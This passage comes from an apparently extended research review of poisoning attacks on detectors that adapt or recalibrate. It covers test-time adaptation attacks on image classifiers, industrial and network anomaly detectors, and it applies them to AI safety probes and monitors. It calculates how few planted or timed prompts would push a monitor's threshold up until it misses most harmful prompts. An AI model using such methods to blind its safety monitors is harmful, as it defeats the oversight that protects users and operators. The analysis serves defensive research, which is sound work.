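Methods that update learned parameters don't have this limit. By the update rule given earlier, one step of entropy minimisation on a prompt $x$ with score $s$ and probability of harm $p$ changes a logistic probe's score for any other prompt $x'$ (ignoring the offset) by

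$$\Delta s(x') = \eta\, s\,p(1-p)\; z(x)\cdot z(x').$$

When the two prompts have similar standardised activations, the product $z(x)\cdot z(x')$ is positive, so the update on $x$ raises the score of $x'$ if $x$ scored above zero and lowers it if $x$ scored below. Suppose an adversary sends a harmful prompt that scores −1, which means the probe gives it a 27% probability of harm. The update lowers the score of every similar prompt $x'$ by about $0.2\,\eta\, z(x)\cdot z(x')$. If another user's harmful prompt on the same subject now scores below zero too, the update on that prompt moves the weights further in the same direction.

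Self-labels have a similar effect. In a scheme that keeps all its past data, like the weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested, a wrong label stays in the training set of every later detector. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes how errors can start before the first update. A shift in the data can push inputs from different classes into one cluster, and entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping.

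A simple model of how fast such errors multiply comes from Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The detectors in question flag inputs that look unlike the training data. They keep a bank of outlier examples and add the most unusual-looking inputs from each batch, even when the batch contains no real outliers. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong examples in the bank. Balachandran found that the chance of the next addition being wrong is close to a straight line, $q(\rho) = a + b\rho$, where $a$ is the error rate with a clean bank and $b$ measures how strongly old errors cause new ones. For $b$ below 1, the bank settles at

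$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

The measured value of $b$ was about 0.95, so the bank multiplies the initial error rate by about 20. If the detector has a 1% error rate with a clean bank, about 20% of the bank ends up wrong, and a 5% error rate is enough to fill the bank with errors. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the bank was wrong, and AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without adaptation. In a replication with new random seeds, the drop was 0.114. These drops occurred without an adversary, but the formula implies that if an adversary raised $a$, the bank would multiply that increase too.

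Errors do not always build up like this. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran Tent and two other methods on corrupted images for 256 batches without a reset, and none of the methods collapsed. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary data over short periods, but the stream was far shorter than the one on which Press and colleagues saw Tent fail, and it contained no malicious inputs.

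### An attack from inside the batch

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate that malicious inputs can exploit these mechanisms, using a method they called the Distribution Invading Attack. In each trial, they picked a random image from a batch of 200 and a random wrong label, then tried to make the classifier give the image that label. They could add malicious images to the batch but could not change the chosen image.

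Wu and colleagues used three standard sets of corrupted images: CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C (small pictures in 10 and 100 categories) and ImageNet-C (photographs in 1,000 categories). They tested six adaptation methods: batch normalisation alone, Tent, and four kinds of self-labelling. The attacker knew the classifier's current parameters and could read the other images in the batch, which Wu and colleagues conceded in an early version of the paper might be hard to arrange. The attacker had no access to the training data and, in most experiments, did not need to know which adaptation method was in use.

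| Dataset | Malicious share of batch | Success rate across the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 46–55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 72–94% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | about 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 93–99% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 100% |

The same malicious images would not have affected the target if the model had been frozen. The attack was usually most successful against batch normalisation alone, which makes sense because Wu and colleagues designed the images to exploit only the batch statistics. Updating learned parameters as well gave little protection. With 5% malicious images on ImageNet-C, it lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points.

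Wu and colleagues also tried to make the classifier less accurate on all the other images in the batch. Under batch normalisation alone, making 20% of the images malicious raised the error rate on the others from 11% to 28% on CIFAR-10-C and from 35% to 58% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 10% malicious images raised it from 48% to 79%. An operator might notice errors on that scale, but a targeted attack can be much less visible. One version of the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C still succeeded more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on the other images by only about two percentage points.

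The attack can still succeed when the attacker cannot see other users' images. Wu and colleagues tested this on one type of corruption in ImageNet-C by designing the attack with training-set images in place of the other users' images. With 2.5% malicious images, the success rate against Tent fell from 92% to 52%, and to 44% when the attacker also did not know which batch the target would be in. With 5%, it was 92% in both cases. So the attacker can make up for most of the missing knowledge by sending more inputs, although these attackers still knew the model's parameters. The countermeasures Wu and colleagues tried weakened the attack but did not stop it.

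### Attacks without access to the model

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, tested a much weaker attacker, who could send images to the classifier but could not see its parameters or outputs, or control when the images arrived relative to other people's. The attacker did know which adaptation method the classifier used and had a dataset similar to its training data. For most of the attacks, the researchers trained a substitute model on that dataset and used it to design the malicious images. The attacks aimed only to lower the classifier's accuracy, which the researchers measured on 1,000 separate images.

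They attacked four methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, both clean and corrupted:

- Test-time training (TTT) updates most of the network by having it guess how far each new image has been rotated.
- Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA) keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics and updates them with each new image.
- Tent minimises entropy.
- Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) uses self-labels, with a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong ones.

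The most striking result was against DUA, where ten malicious images lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. The attacker didn't need a substitute model to make these images, since random noise was enough to distort the statistics.

DUA's update rule explains why so few images had such a large effect. The first image after deployment gets a weight of about 10% in the running averages, and the weight of each later image shrinks towards 0.5%. With Cong and colleagues' settings, the first ten images together make up more than half of those averages. Once the weight has reached its minimum, the next ten make up only about 5%. The result therefore shows that whoever supplies the first inputs has a great deal of influence over a system that adapts quickly when it starts, but not that any ten images could have the same effect later.

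The other methods, except TTT, were harder to attack. TTT's accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images fell from a little over 60% to 31% after 50 malicious images and 27% after 100. The researchers attacked Tent and RPL with 40 batches of 200 malicious images each. With Tent, accuracy fell by 13 points on foggy images and 15 points on low-contrast images. With RPL, it fell by 8 and 10 points. In a more realistic mixture, where each image had a 20% chance of being malicious, Tent's accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points, depending on the type of image.

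Ordinary data can also undo the damage. DUA's accuracy on blurred images was 66% when it received 500 malicious images followed by 500 ordinary blurred ones, and 44% when the order was reversed. An adversary attacking a system like this therefore has to keep sending malicious inputs or send them just before they want it to fail. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that recovery is inevitable under their attacks, but point out that a temporary failure can be enough to cause an accident.

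Later researchers have made the attacks more selective. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, note that many earlier attacks are easy to notice because they also affect images similar to the target, so the classifier starts to give one label unusually often. Their attack affects only images that carry a chosen visual marker. The attacker has the original model's weights but does not know the adaptation method or see other users' images. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and the overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal. If a similar attack worked on a safety monitor, the monitor could miss a chosen group of prompts while its overall flag rate hardly changed.

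### What carries over to a safety probe

Any probe that re-estimates its normalisation or threshold on live traffic has this basic weakness. This comparison is an inference, except where it uses Shire and Kim's measurements.

The bell-curve probe described earlier has a threshold of 2.33 and a 75% detection rate. Suppose it reads a single activation that has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 on harmless prompts. If the deployer restandardises the probe on 200 prompts, five of which have an activation of 10, the threshold rises to 4.55 and detection falls to 6%. If the five values are −10 instead, detection falls to 15%, and the probe flags none of the five. The damage lasts longer than in an image classifier that computes new statistics for every batch, because the probe uses the distorted values until the next recalibration.

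Other features of the image attacks probably do not carry over. A linear probe has no batch-normalisation layers inside it, and standardises its inputs only once. With new means $\mu'_j$ and spreads $\sigma'_j$, its score is

$$s(x) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sigma'_j}\,h_j(x) + \Big(b - \sum_j \frac{w_j\,\mu'_j}{\sigma'_j}\Big).$$

The means appear only in the constant term, so distorting them moves every prompt's score by the same amount. The spreads change how much each activation counts, so inflating the spread of the most informative activations makes the probe worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Neither distortion gives the adversary the fine control over one chosen image that Wu and colleagues gained by distorting many layers in succession. Their attack was also weaker on a network with fewer normalisation layers. With 20% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded 79%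 of the time with 16 such layers and 93% with 28. A general loss of detection therefore seems a more realistic threat to a linear probe than an attack on one chosen prompt.

It may also be hard to write prompts that produce extreme activations, because a prompt consists of words and reaches the probe only through the language model, whereas an attacker can adjust an image's pixels almost continuously. Shire and Kim tested a simpler attack, in which existing harmful prompts with high probe scores made up part of the live traffic. Restandardising on this traffic lowered detection by 10 points once the malicious share reached 10% on one safety dataset and 25% on the other. Those shares are larger than Wu and colleagues needed on ImageNet-C, but they are only weak evidence that probes are safer, because the attacker did not write new prompts.

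The other important difference is that safety monitors need low false-positive rates, which makes probes more vulnerable in one respect. The image experiments measured whether the classifier chose the right category, while safety monitors have to separate a few harmful prompts from very many harmless ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) evaluates its monitors at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses 1% for its main results. A 1% threshold depends on the few highest scores in the reference data, so an adversary can move it with a few inputs that score above it, even if none are extreme. Suppose five of the bell-curve probe's 1,000 reference prompts are harmful and score 3, a typical score for a harmful prompt. Re-setting the threshold on these prompts raises it from 2.33 to 2.57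 and lowers detection from 75% to 66%, while restandardising on the same prompts lowers detection only to 73%.

Real monitors are sensitive to the choice of reference data even without an attack. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* compares thresholds for the same monitors set on harmless prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, each with a 1% false-positive rate on its own collection. A linear probe let through 270 of 344 test requests with the threshold from the first collection and 326 with the threshold from the second, where more of the harmless prompts had high scores.

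A probe that retrains its weights can also be attacked through a route that doesn't involve batch normalisation. The networks in Cong and colleagues' TTT experiments normalised each image separately, and the attack still worked because it changed the learned weights. Shire and Kim also cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who demonstrated poisoning against the update process of jailbreak classifiers, which is much closer than the image-classifier experiments to how a safety monitor would retrain itself.

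## The case that the danger is overstated

Some researchers accept that adaptation creates these weaknesses but think they are less serious than the published experiments suggest. The attackers in those experiments often knew things that an ordinary user of a deployed system couldn't find out. If the attacks stop working without that knowledge, deployers have less reason to give up the benefits of recalibration.

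### What a real attacker would lack

Su and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. They reject Wu and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows the classifier's current parameters and has access to other users' inputs, because neither would normally be true of an outside user of a cloud service.

Querying the model is also a problem for the attacker. Standard methods of designing an attack on an unseen model send it many slight variations of the same input. A service might notice this, and each query to an adaptive model changes the model the attacker is trying to measure. Su and colleagues therefore count every query towards the attacker's budget. They also think it unrealistic for an attacker to send all the malicious inputs before any ordinary ones arrive, as Cong and colleagues did in most of their tests.

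Su and colleagues instead propose a setting in which the attacker starts from the classifier's initial weights, which would be public if the deployer had used an open model. The attacker trains a copy to imitate the current model, using the classifier's outputs for the attacker's own images, and then designs malicious images on the copy. The general description allows malicious and ordinary images to share a batch, but the experiments place malicious batches between ordinary ones.

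This attacker is still powerful in some ways. By default, they supply half of all the images and can change each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

### How adaptive classifiers held up

Su and colleagues adapted Wu's and Cong's attacks to these conditions and added two of their own. One uses images that leave the classifier uncertain, which causes large updates in methods like Tent. The other uses images that make it confidently wrong, which gets past methods that ignore inputs the classifier is uncertain about. The table shows the share of ordinary CIFAR-10-C images that the classifier got wrong. The attack columns give the worse of the two results.

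| Method | How it limits bad updates | No attack | Wu's and Cong's attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | It doesn't | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| RPL | Less sensitive to wrong self-labels | 21.0% | 22.4% | 72.4% |
| EATA | Ignores undecided inputs, stays near the original weights | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | Filters inputs and avoids unstable updates | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | Averages weights over time and restores some original ones | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
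| ROID | Keeps blending in the original weights | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

The older attacks did little harm to any method except Tent. The new ones ruined Tent and RPL but raised the error of CoTTA and ROID by less than three percentage points. Su and colleagues therefore conclude that adaptive methods are more robust than researchers had believed.

A frozen classifier, which nobody could poison, got 43.8% of the same images wrong, so SAR, CoTTA and ROID did much better even under constant attack. On ImageNet-C, the frozen classifier got about 82% wrong, while the worst result for any adaptive method under any attack was 78%, so a deployer who refused to adapt for fear of poisoning would have had more errors. Adaptation was not always better on CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen classifier's error was 46.2%. Tent and RPL were already above that without an attack, and attacks pushed EATA and SAR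 above it as well.

CoTTA's resistance may also be partly temporary. Su and colleagues attribute it to weight averaging, which stops a few bad batches from changing the model quickly. But Sójka and colleagues found that averaging only delays the build-up of errors on long streams, even without an attack.

Keeping the model's current weights secret gives little protection if the attacker can see its outputs, which undermines part of the argument. An attack using a copy of the model learned from those outputs worked almost as well as one with full access. Tent's error was about 74% with either, and EATA's was 45% with the copy and 52% with full access. An attacker who had only the initial weights, and no outputs to learn from, raised Tent's error to 63% but EATA's to only 24%.

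This is fairly good news for safety monitors. An image classifier is built to give users an answer, but a monitor doesn't need to show them its score. A user would learn at most whether a prompt got through, and not even that if the monitor only alerts staff. The monitored model and the probe may also be private, so that an outsider wouldn't have the initial weights. Nobody has run Su and colleagues' experiment on an activation probe under these conditions, but I expect the attacker would do worse.

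### An attack that needs no labels

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) began by testing a different unrealistic assumption, that the attacker knows the correct label of every image in the batch. Wu and colleagues' attacker had these labels, but deployers use test-time adaptation because nobody has them. When Rifat and colleagues replaced the true labels with the classifier's own predictions, the attack almost stopped working. For a classifier that adapts only its normalisation, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.0% without an attack, 34.1% when the attacker had true labels, and 21.0% when the attacker had predictions.

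This result is weaker evidence that the danger is overstated than it looks, because Rifat and colleagues then designed an attack for the harder conditions, the Feature Collapse Attack. It disturbs the internal features that the classifier uses to tell categories apart. It doesn't need the true labels, because it doesn't aim for particular wrong answers. It raised the error to 38.9%, higher than the original attack did with true labels. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the two attacks were within two percentage points of each other for all five adaptive methods.

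The failure of an old attack under new conditions is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe. In Su and colleagues' own experiments, Wu's attack, adapted to their setting, raised RPL's error by less than one point, but an attack designed for that setting raised it by 51 points.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers give different impressions of how robust adaptive methods are, but they measure different things. Rifat and colleagues put the malicious images in the same batch as the images they are meant to affect, and treat each batch as a separate trial. In their main experiments, an insider gives the attacker the current weights. When the attacker had only the initial weights, the attack did two to three points worse on CIFAR-10-C. In both versions, the attacker designs the malicious images using the other images in the batch, which is one of the things Su and colleagues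 rule out.

In Su and colleagues' experiments, the malicious batches come earlier, so the damage has to persist in the learned weights. The following results are for CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious images, and those from Rifat and colleagues are for an attacker who has only the initial weights.

| Method | Su and colleagues: no attack | Su and colleagues: attack | Rifat and colleagues: no attack | Rifat and colleagues: attack |
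|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 20.4% | 62.2% | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| EATA | 17.8% | 28.3% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 34.8% |

The exact numbers aren't comparable, because the networks and corruption severity differ, and Su and colleagues' attacker could change each pixel nearly ten times as much. The pattern across methods is more informative. Rifat and colleagues' attack had almost the same effect on every method, including the one that adapts only its normalisation (36.0%). This suggests that most of the damage came through the shared batch statistics, which more careful weight updates can't protect. In the other experiments, the result depended heavily on how the method updates its weights.

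The results are compatible because SAR can be largely unaffected by earlier malicious batches and still misclassify an image that shares a batch with malicious images. Rifat and colleagues didn't test CoTTA or ROID, so their paper doesn't challenge Su and colleagues' most encouraging results.

A safety monitor could face either problem. If it retrains on its own labels, Su and colleagues' results are more relevant, and they support using methods that change the weights slowly. If it re-estimates its normalisation or threshold on a pool of live traffic, malicious prompts in the pool affect the new values directly, so a careful rule for updating weights doesn't help. However, an outside user wouldn't see the other prompts in the pool.

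The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen reached its 90% success rate when the attacker supplied as many images as everyone else combined. When the attacker's share varied between 10% and 50% and was usually near the bottom of that range, the success rate fell to about 38%. It fell to about 13% against a classifier that averages its weights over time, but simple alterations to the malicious images, such as blurring and cropping, raised it again to about 41%. Sceptics can fairly say that an outsider with a small share of the traffic is much less dangerous than the early experiments implied. There is less support for the claim that secrecy about the model and its users is enough, because the attack needs neither the current weights nor other users' images.

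### The same dispute over industrial detectors

Researchers who protect factories and utilities have debated a similar problem. An industrial control system reads sensors and operates pumps and valves. Some detectors for these systems use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal sensor readings. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction is too far from the actual readings. Physical processes drift, so operators retrain the detector on recent data. An intruder who controls a sensor could therefore shift its readings gradually until the detector treats a dangerous value as normal.

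In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether an attacker could manipulate a detector that retrains on new data. They used ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant built for research. In some of these attacks, a false low reading causes a tank to overflow. The attacker knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule, but the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm.

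The attacker could not hide any of the ten attacks at full size. Four got through when the researchers made them smaller, but adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of these, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. This supports the sceptics more strongly than the image results do in one respect, because the attacker had full knowledge and still failed. Kravchik and Shabtai think the structure of the data helped. Physical laws link the readings, so a false water level is likely to contradict the flow meter's reading.

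*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) soon contradicted this result. It used readings from the same plant and the same two methods of generating malicious data, and tested seven of the ten attacks. The simpler method hid all seven from a detector that processed two time steps at a time, and six from one that processed 30.

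Several things had changed between the papers:

- The three attacks they left out included the two most extreme.
- The first paper used recorded attacks. In one of these, a false water level reached 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. The follow-up simulated the attacks by altering normal data, and no alteration was larger than the width of the normal range.
- The detector had a different output layer and a different training procedure.

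Smaller attacks are probably not the whole explanation. In the first paper, two attacks on the same tank failed once the detector tracked four signals, even after the researchers scaled the attacks down. In the follow-up, both succeeded against a detector that tracked the same four signals with the same threshold. The new simulation or the new training procedure probably contributed, but neither paper tests the changes one at a time.

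On artificial signals, the larger attacks by Kravchik and colleagues often needed more malicious data than the whole original training set, which would give an operator time to notice. With unlimited time, however, they could make the detector accept almost any target that its output layer allowed. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated chemical plant and found that systems under active control are difficult to poison.

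Expecting the same protection for a safety monitor would be risky, because a false reading from a water tank has to agree with the pumps and valves around it, but a user can write almost any prompt without contradicting other users' prompts.

### Opponents who choose their target and their moment

The limits that Su and colleagues set apply to an outside user, not to an insider who can edit the stored reference data or a contractor who produces the model update. Sceptics would have to argue that attackers of these two kinds are rare or easy to catch, and the experiments on images don't address that.

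The argument has a gap even for outside users. Su and colleagues measure robustness as average error over all ordinary images, but someone attacking a safety monitor may care about only one kind of prompt. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of 1,000 harmful test prompts, and 30 of the prompts concern a particular poison. If an attack makes the monitor miss all 30, its overall detection rate falls only to about 73%. The small increases in error for CoTTA and ROID could hide a failure of this size, although nothing in the results suggests that they do.

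Averages over randomly chosen targets have a similar problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks on ordinary training data and found that some test examples are much easier to poison than others, and that they could predict which ones from a clean model alone. An attacker with several acceptable targets could make the same predictions and pick the easiest target.

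The attacker can also choose when to act. Su and colleagues found that attacks concentrated in short bursts had similar results to evenly spread ones, but they averaged the error over the whole stream, which doesn't show how bad the classifier was just after a burst. Cong and colleagues found that the same malicious images did much more damage when they arrived last. Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector coped with ten months of jailbreaks, but nobody was timing them around its weekly retraining.

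After restandardising on five extreme prompts, the bell-curve probe caught only 6% of harmful prompts. If a monitor did that badly for one week of the year and caught 75% in the other 51, its average for the year would be 73.7%. But an attacker who caused the bad week would send their harmful prompts that week, and the monitor would catch only 6% of them.

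## How much data, and how much time, an adversary needs

Whether an adversary could cause a bad week like that depends partly on how many inputs they would have to supply. In experiments on image classifiers, the amount needed ranged from ten images to half of all traffic, because the classifiers adapt in different ways. For a safety probe, the amount can largely be calculated from the recalibration rule. It also matters whether the adversary contaminates the data for a single recalibration or shifts the data gradually over many, so that each recalibration starts from the slightly wrong result of the last.

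### Ten prompts in a thousand

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless prompts is normally the tenth-highest score, so changing the 990 scores below it doesn't move the threshold unless one of them rises above it.

Suppose someone replaces $k$ of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that score higher than any harmless prompt. The planted prompts take up $k$ of the ten places at or above the threshold, which leaves $10-k$ places for harmless prompts. The real false-positive rate falls to $(10-k)/(1000-k)$, although the rate on the reference data is still exactly 1%. With ten planted prompts, no harmless prompt reaches the threshold at all, and the threshold equals the lowest score among the planted prompts. In general, if the target rate is $\alpha$ and the planted share is $\rho$, the real rate becomes

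$$\frac{\alpha-\rho}{1-\rho} \quad\text{for } \rho<\alpha,$$

and once $\rho$ reaches $\alpha$, the planted prompts alone determine the threshold.

The table applies this to the bell-curve probe from earlier sections. The adversary has 1,000 harmful prompts and plants the highest-scoring ones.

| Planted prompts among 1,000 | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 66% |
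| 9 | 3.09 | 47% |
| 10 | 5.33 | 1% |

The tenth planted prompt does more damage than the first nine combined, because nine can raise the threshold only to the highest harmless score, while the tenth raises it into the range of the planted prompts' scores.

Shire and Kim found almost the same result on real probes. In the nine cases of their first phase, probes whose thresholds were re-set on 1,000 clean prompts caught 35% to 72% of harmful prompts. When ten of the 1,000 were the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, detection fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Five planted prompts lowered detection by at least ten percentage points for four of the probes, and ten did so for the other five. The results were the same whether the other reference prompts were the stored ones or fresh ones from the same population. Shire and Kim had derived a formula from the threshold rule for how many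 planted prompts would push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and the experiment confirmed it.

This is the strongest evidence for the critics of adaptation, because it concerns activation probes and a repair that otherwise works very well. But the attacker in the experiment could write to the stored reference data, which an outside user can't do, and knew the probe well enough to pick its highest-scoring prompts.

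The second advantage matters a lot. In the bell-curve example, ten random harmful prompts would lower detection from 75% to only about 63%, because some would score below the threshold and the rest would mostly score just above it. Fifty random prompts would lower it to about 20%. An insider who didn't know the scores could still do serious damage, but would have to replace a noticeably larger part of the store.

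A larger reference set doesn't help much by itself, because the adversary needs to plant a fixed share of the prompts. With 10,000 stored prompts, the adversary would need 100. Allowing a higher false-positive rate helps more, since at 5% the adversary would need to plant 50 prompts in a set of 1,000. A lower rate makes manipulation easier, and at 0.1% a single planted prompt in a set that size would determine the threshold. Shire and Kim tested only sets of 1,000, so these figures come from arithmetic.

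### Repairs that use live traffic

A deployer could recalibrate on live traffic instead of the stored prompts. Shire and Kim tested how planted prompts affect two repairs of this kind, again using existing harmful prompts with high scores. Before the attack, 1% of the traffic was harmful.

| Repair | Reference data | Planted share that cost 10 points of detection | Planted share that left detection below 2% |
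|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set | Stored or fresh harmless prompts | 0.5% to 1% | 1% |
| Quantile transfer | Live traffic | 1% | 2% |
| Restandardisation | Live traffic | 10% to 25% | Not reported |

Quantile transfer keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant, so it is harder to manipulate only because there are more places above the threshold for an adversary to fill. In the bell-curve example, about ten harmless prompts and seven or eight harmful ones per 1,000 reach the old threshold. Ten planted prompts fill ten of those 17 places and lower detection to about 55%, while 20 fill them all. Shire and Kim's probes detected fewer harmful prompts, so they had about 14 to 17 places. They still caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts when ten prompts were planted, but only 0.9% to 1.8% when 20 were.

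An attacker doesn't need to know which prompts score highest to manipulate quantile transfer, since sending more ordinary harmful prompts also works. When harmful traffic rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's test, described earlier, detection fell from about 40% to about 22% on one safety dataset and from about 70% to about 32% on another. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting false alarms. A surge of genuine misuse would have the same effect, even with no intent to manipulate the monitor.

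Restandardisation looks much more robust, but probably partly because its effective threshold happened to start low. It had left the false-positive rate far above its target even before the attack, and a threshold that low can rise a long way before detection suffers. The attack was also mild, because it used existing prompts, whose activations are within the normal range. An adversary who could produce unusual activations would need far fewer inputs, as the earlier example of five extreme prompts showed.

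The most encouraging result is for realignment, which fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's. Shire and Kim predicted that a planted share of at most 1% would change the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in at least 80% of cases, but it did so in only 5 of 162. All five were in the study's second phase and used the ridge version of the map. The Procrustes version was never affected this much.

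This is likely because fitting the map doesn't require assuming which prompts are harmless, so a planted prompt only adds another correct pair of old and new activations. When a threshold is reset, the same prompt is wrongly counted as harmless.

This robustness is of limited practical use because realignment often leaves the false-positive rate off target. A deployer who corrects the rate by resetting the threshold on the same contaminated prompts is again exposed to the original attack. The test also measured only false positives under attack and didn't include newly written prompts.

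### What a 1% share costs

The same percentage of calibration data can take very different amounts of work to plant. In a stored reference set of 1,000 prompts, 1% is ten prompts. An insider needs to plant them only once, and they affect every later recalibration until someone removes them. Suppose instead that a service handles a million prompts a day and recalibrates by quantile transfer on a random 1,000 of them. An outside user would have to send about 20,000 prompts that day to make up 2% of the sample on average. Raising the harmful share of the sample from 1% to 5% would take about 42,000 harmful prompts.

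Those numbers are large for one person typing but small for an automated attack. They are much smaller on a service with less traffic, or if the deployer recalibrates separately for each customer or language. An adversary who knew when the deployer collected the sample could concentrate their prompts in that period. Shire and Kim don't assume that an attacker can choose when a model update arrives. The producer of the update can choose, but doesn't need to contaminate any reference data.

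Each time the deployer re-sets the threshold, the new value also depends only on the current sample. If the next sample is clean, the threshold returns to its correct value, so an outside user has to keep supplying prompts for as long as they want the monitor to fail.

Monitors that retrain their weights don't follow that simple counting rule, but a small share of malicious data can be enough to manipulate them too. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested attacks on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Adding 101 malicious messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed that an adversary can also poison the retraining loop of a classifier that detects jailbreaks.

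### Moving the centre a little at a time

Some detectors update continuously on the inputs they have accepted. An adversary can send inputs that are unusual but still acceptable, wait for the detector to adjust, and then send slightly more unusual ones. How long this induced drift takes depends heavily on how much old data the detector keeps.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) mathematically analyses a simple detector that researchers have often used to find intrusions in computer networks. The detector keeps the mean of its data, called the centre, and flags any input more than a distance $r$ from it. Only accepted inputs change the centre, and $r$ stays fixed. The adversary wants to move the centre a distance $D$ so that the detector accepts an input it would now flag. Kloft and Laskov assume that the adversary always knows the detector's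 exact state and can add data but not alter or remove any.

An accepted input can be at most $r$ from the centre, so the most effective inputs lie exactly that far away in the desired direction. If the detector remembers everything and has $m$ points so far, the next such input moves the centre by $r/(m+1)$. Each input therefore moves it less than the one before. By the time the data have grown from $n$ points to $N$, the total movement is

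$$D = r\sum_{m=n}^{N-1}\frac{1}{m+1} \approx r\ln\frac{N}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx n\,e^{D/r}.$$

Now suppose the detector keeps a fixed window of $n$ points, which lets it follow real changes in the data. In the simplest version, each new point takes the place of an average one, and every planted input moves the centre by $r/n$. After $i$ inputs,

$$D = \frac{i\,r}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i = \frac{nD}{r}.$$

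The number of inputs grows exponentially with distance in one case and only linearly in the other. The table shows the difference for $n = 1{,}000$.

| Distance to move the centre | Inputs needed, fixed window | Inputs needed, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 r | 180 | about 200 |
| r | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3 r | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
| 10 r | 10,000 | about 22 million |

The linear result doesn't depend much on which old point the detector discards. Kloft and Laskov found the same average rate when it discards a random point, and they argue that discarding the oldest is no safer. In their simulations, the centre also moved at a steady rate when the detector discarded the point most similar to the new one, although they had expected this rule to resist more because it keeps the remaining data varied. Under this rule, the centre moved faster when the data had more dimensions. This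 is a bad sign for detectors that use a language model's activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

Unlimited memory is a weaker defence than the bottom row suggests, for two reasons. First, it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes. If users' prompts shift by $10r$, a detector with unlimited memory will need the same 22 million points to catch up.

Real attacks also may not have to move the centre far. Kloft and Laskov measured the distance for 20 types of attack on web servers, using requests recorded on a real network. The attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and over such short distances the two kinds of detector are almost equally easy to move. In an experiment with the most-similar-out rule and a detector that started with 250 training requests, the adversary never needed to add more than 35% of that number, which is fewer than 90 requests.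 Kravchik and Shabtai found that some attacks on a water plant's detector succeeded only after they had scaled the attacks down, which also fits the idea that distance matters.

A safety monitor could be in a similar position. Suppose a version of the bell-curve monitor tracks the mean score of the prompts it accepts and flags any score at least 2.33 above that mean. Raising the mean by 0.67, or 0.29 times the allowed distance, would let through half of all harmful prompts instead of a quarter. If the mean starts out based on 1,000 points, this would take an adversary about 290 inputs with a fixed window and 330 with unlimited memory. Getting the monitor to miss 99% of harmful prompts would take about 1,300 inputs with a fixed window and 2,600 with unlimited memory.

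### Why a small share of traffic limits the drift

These calculations assume that every new input comes from the adversary. On a real service, honest inputs arrive as well and pull the centre back. Let $\nu$ be the adversary's share of traffic, and suppose the honest inputs stay centred where they were. When the centre is a distance $D$ from that point, an adversary's input moves it forward by $r/n$ and an honest one moves it back by $D/n$ on average. The movement stops when the two effects balance:

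$$\nu r = (1-\nu)D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r.$$

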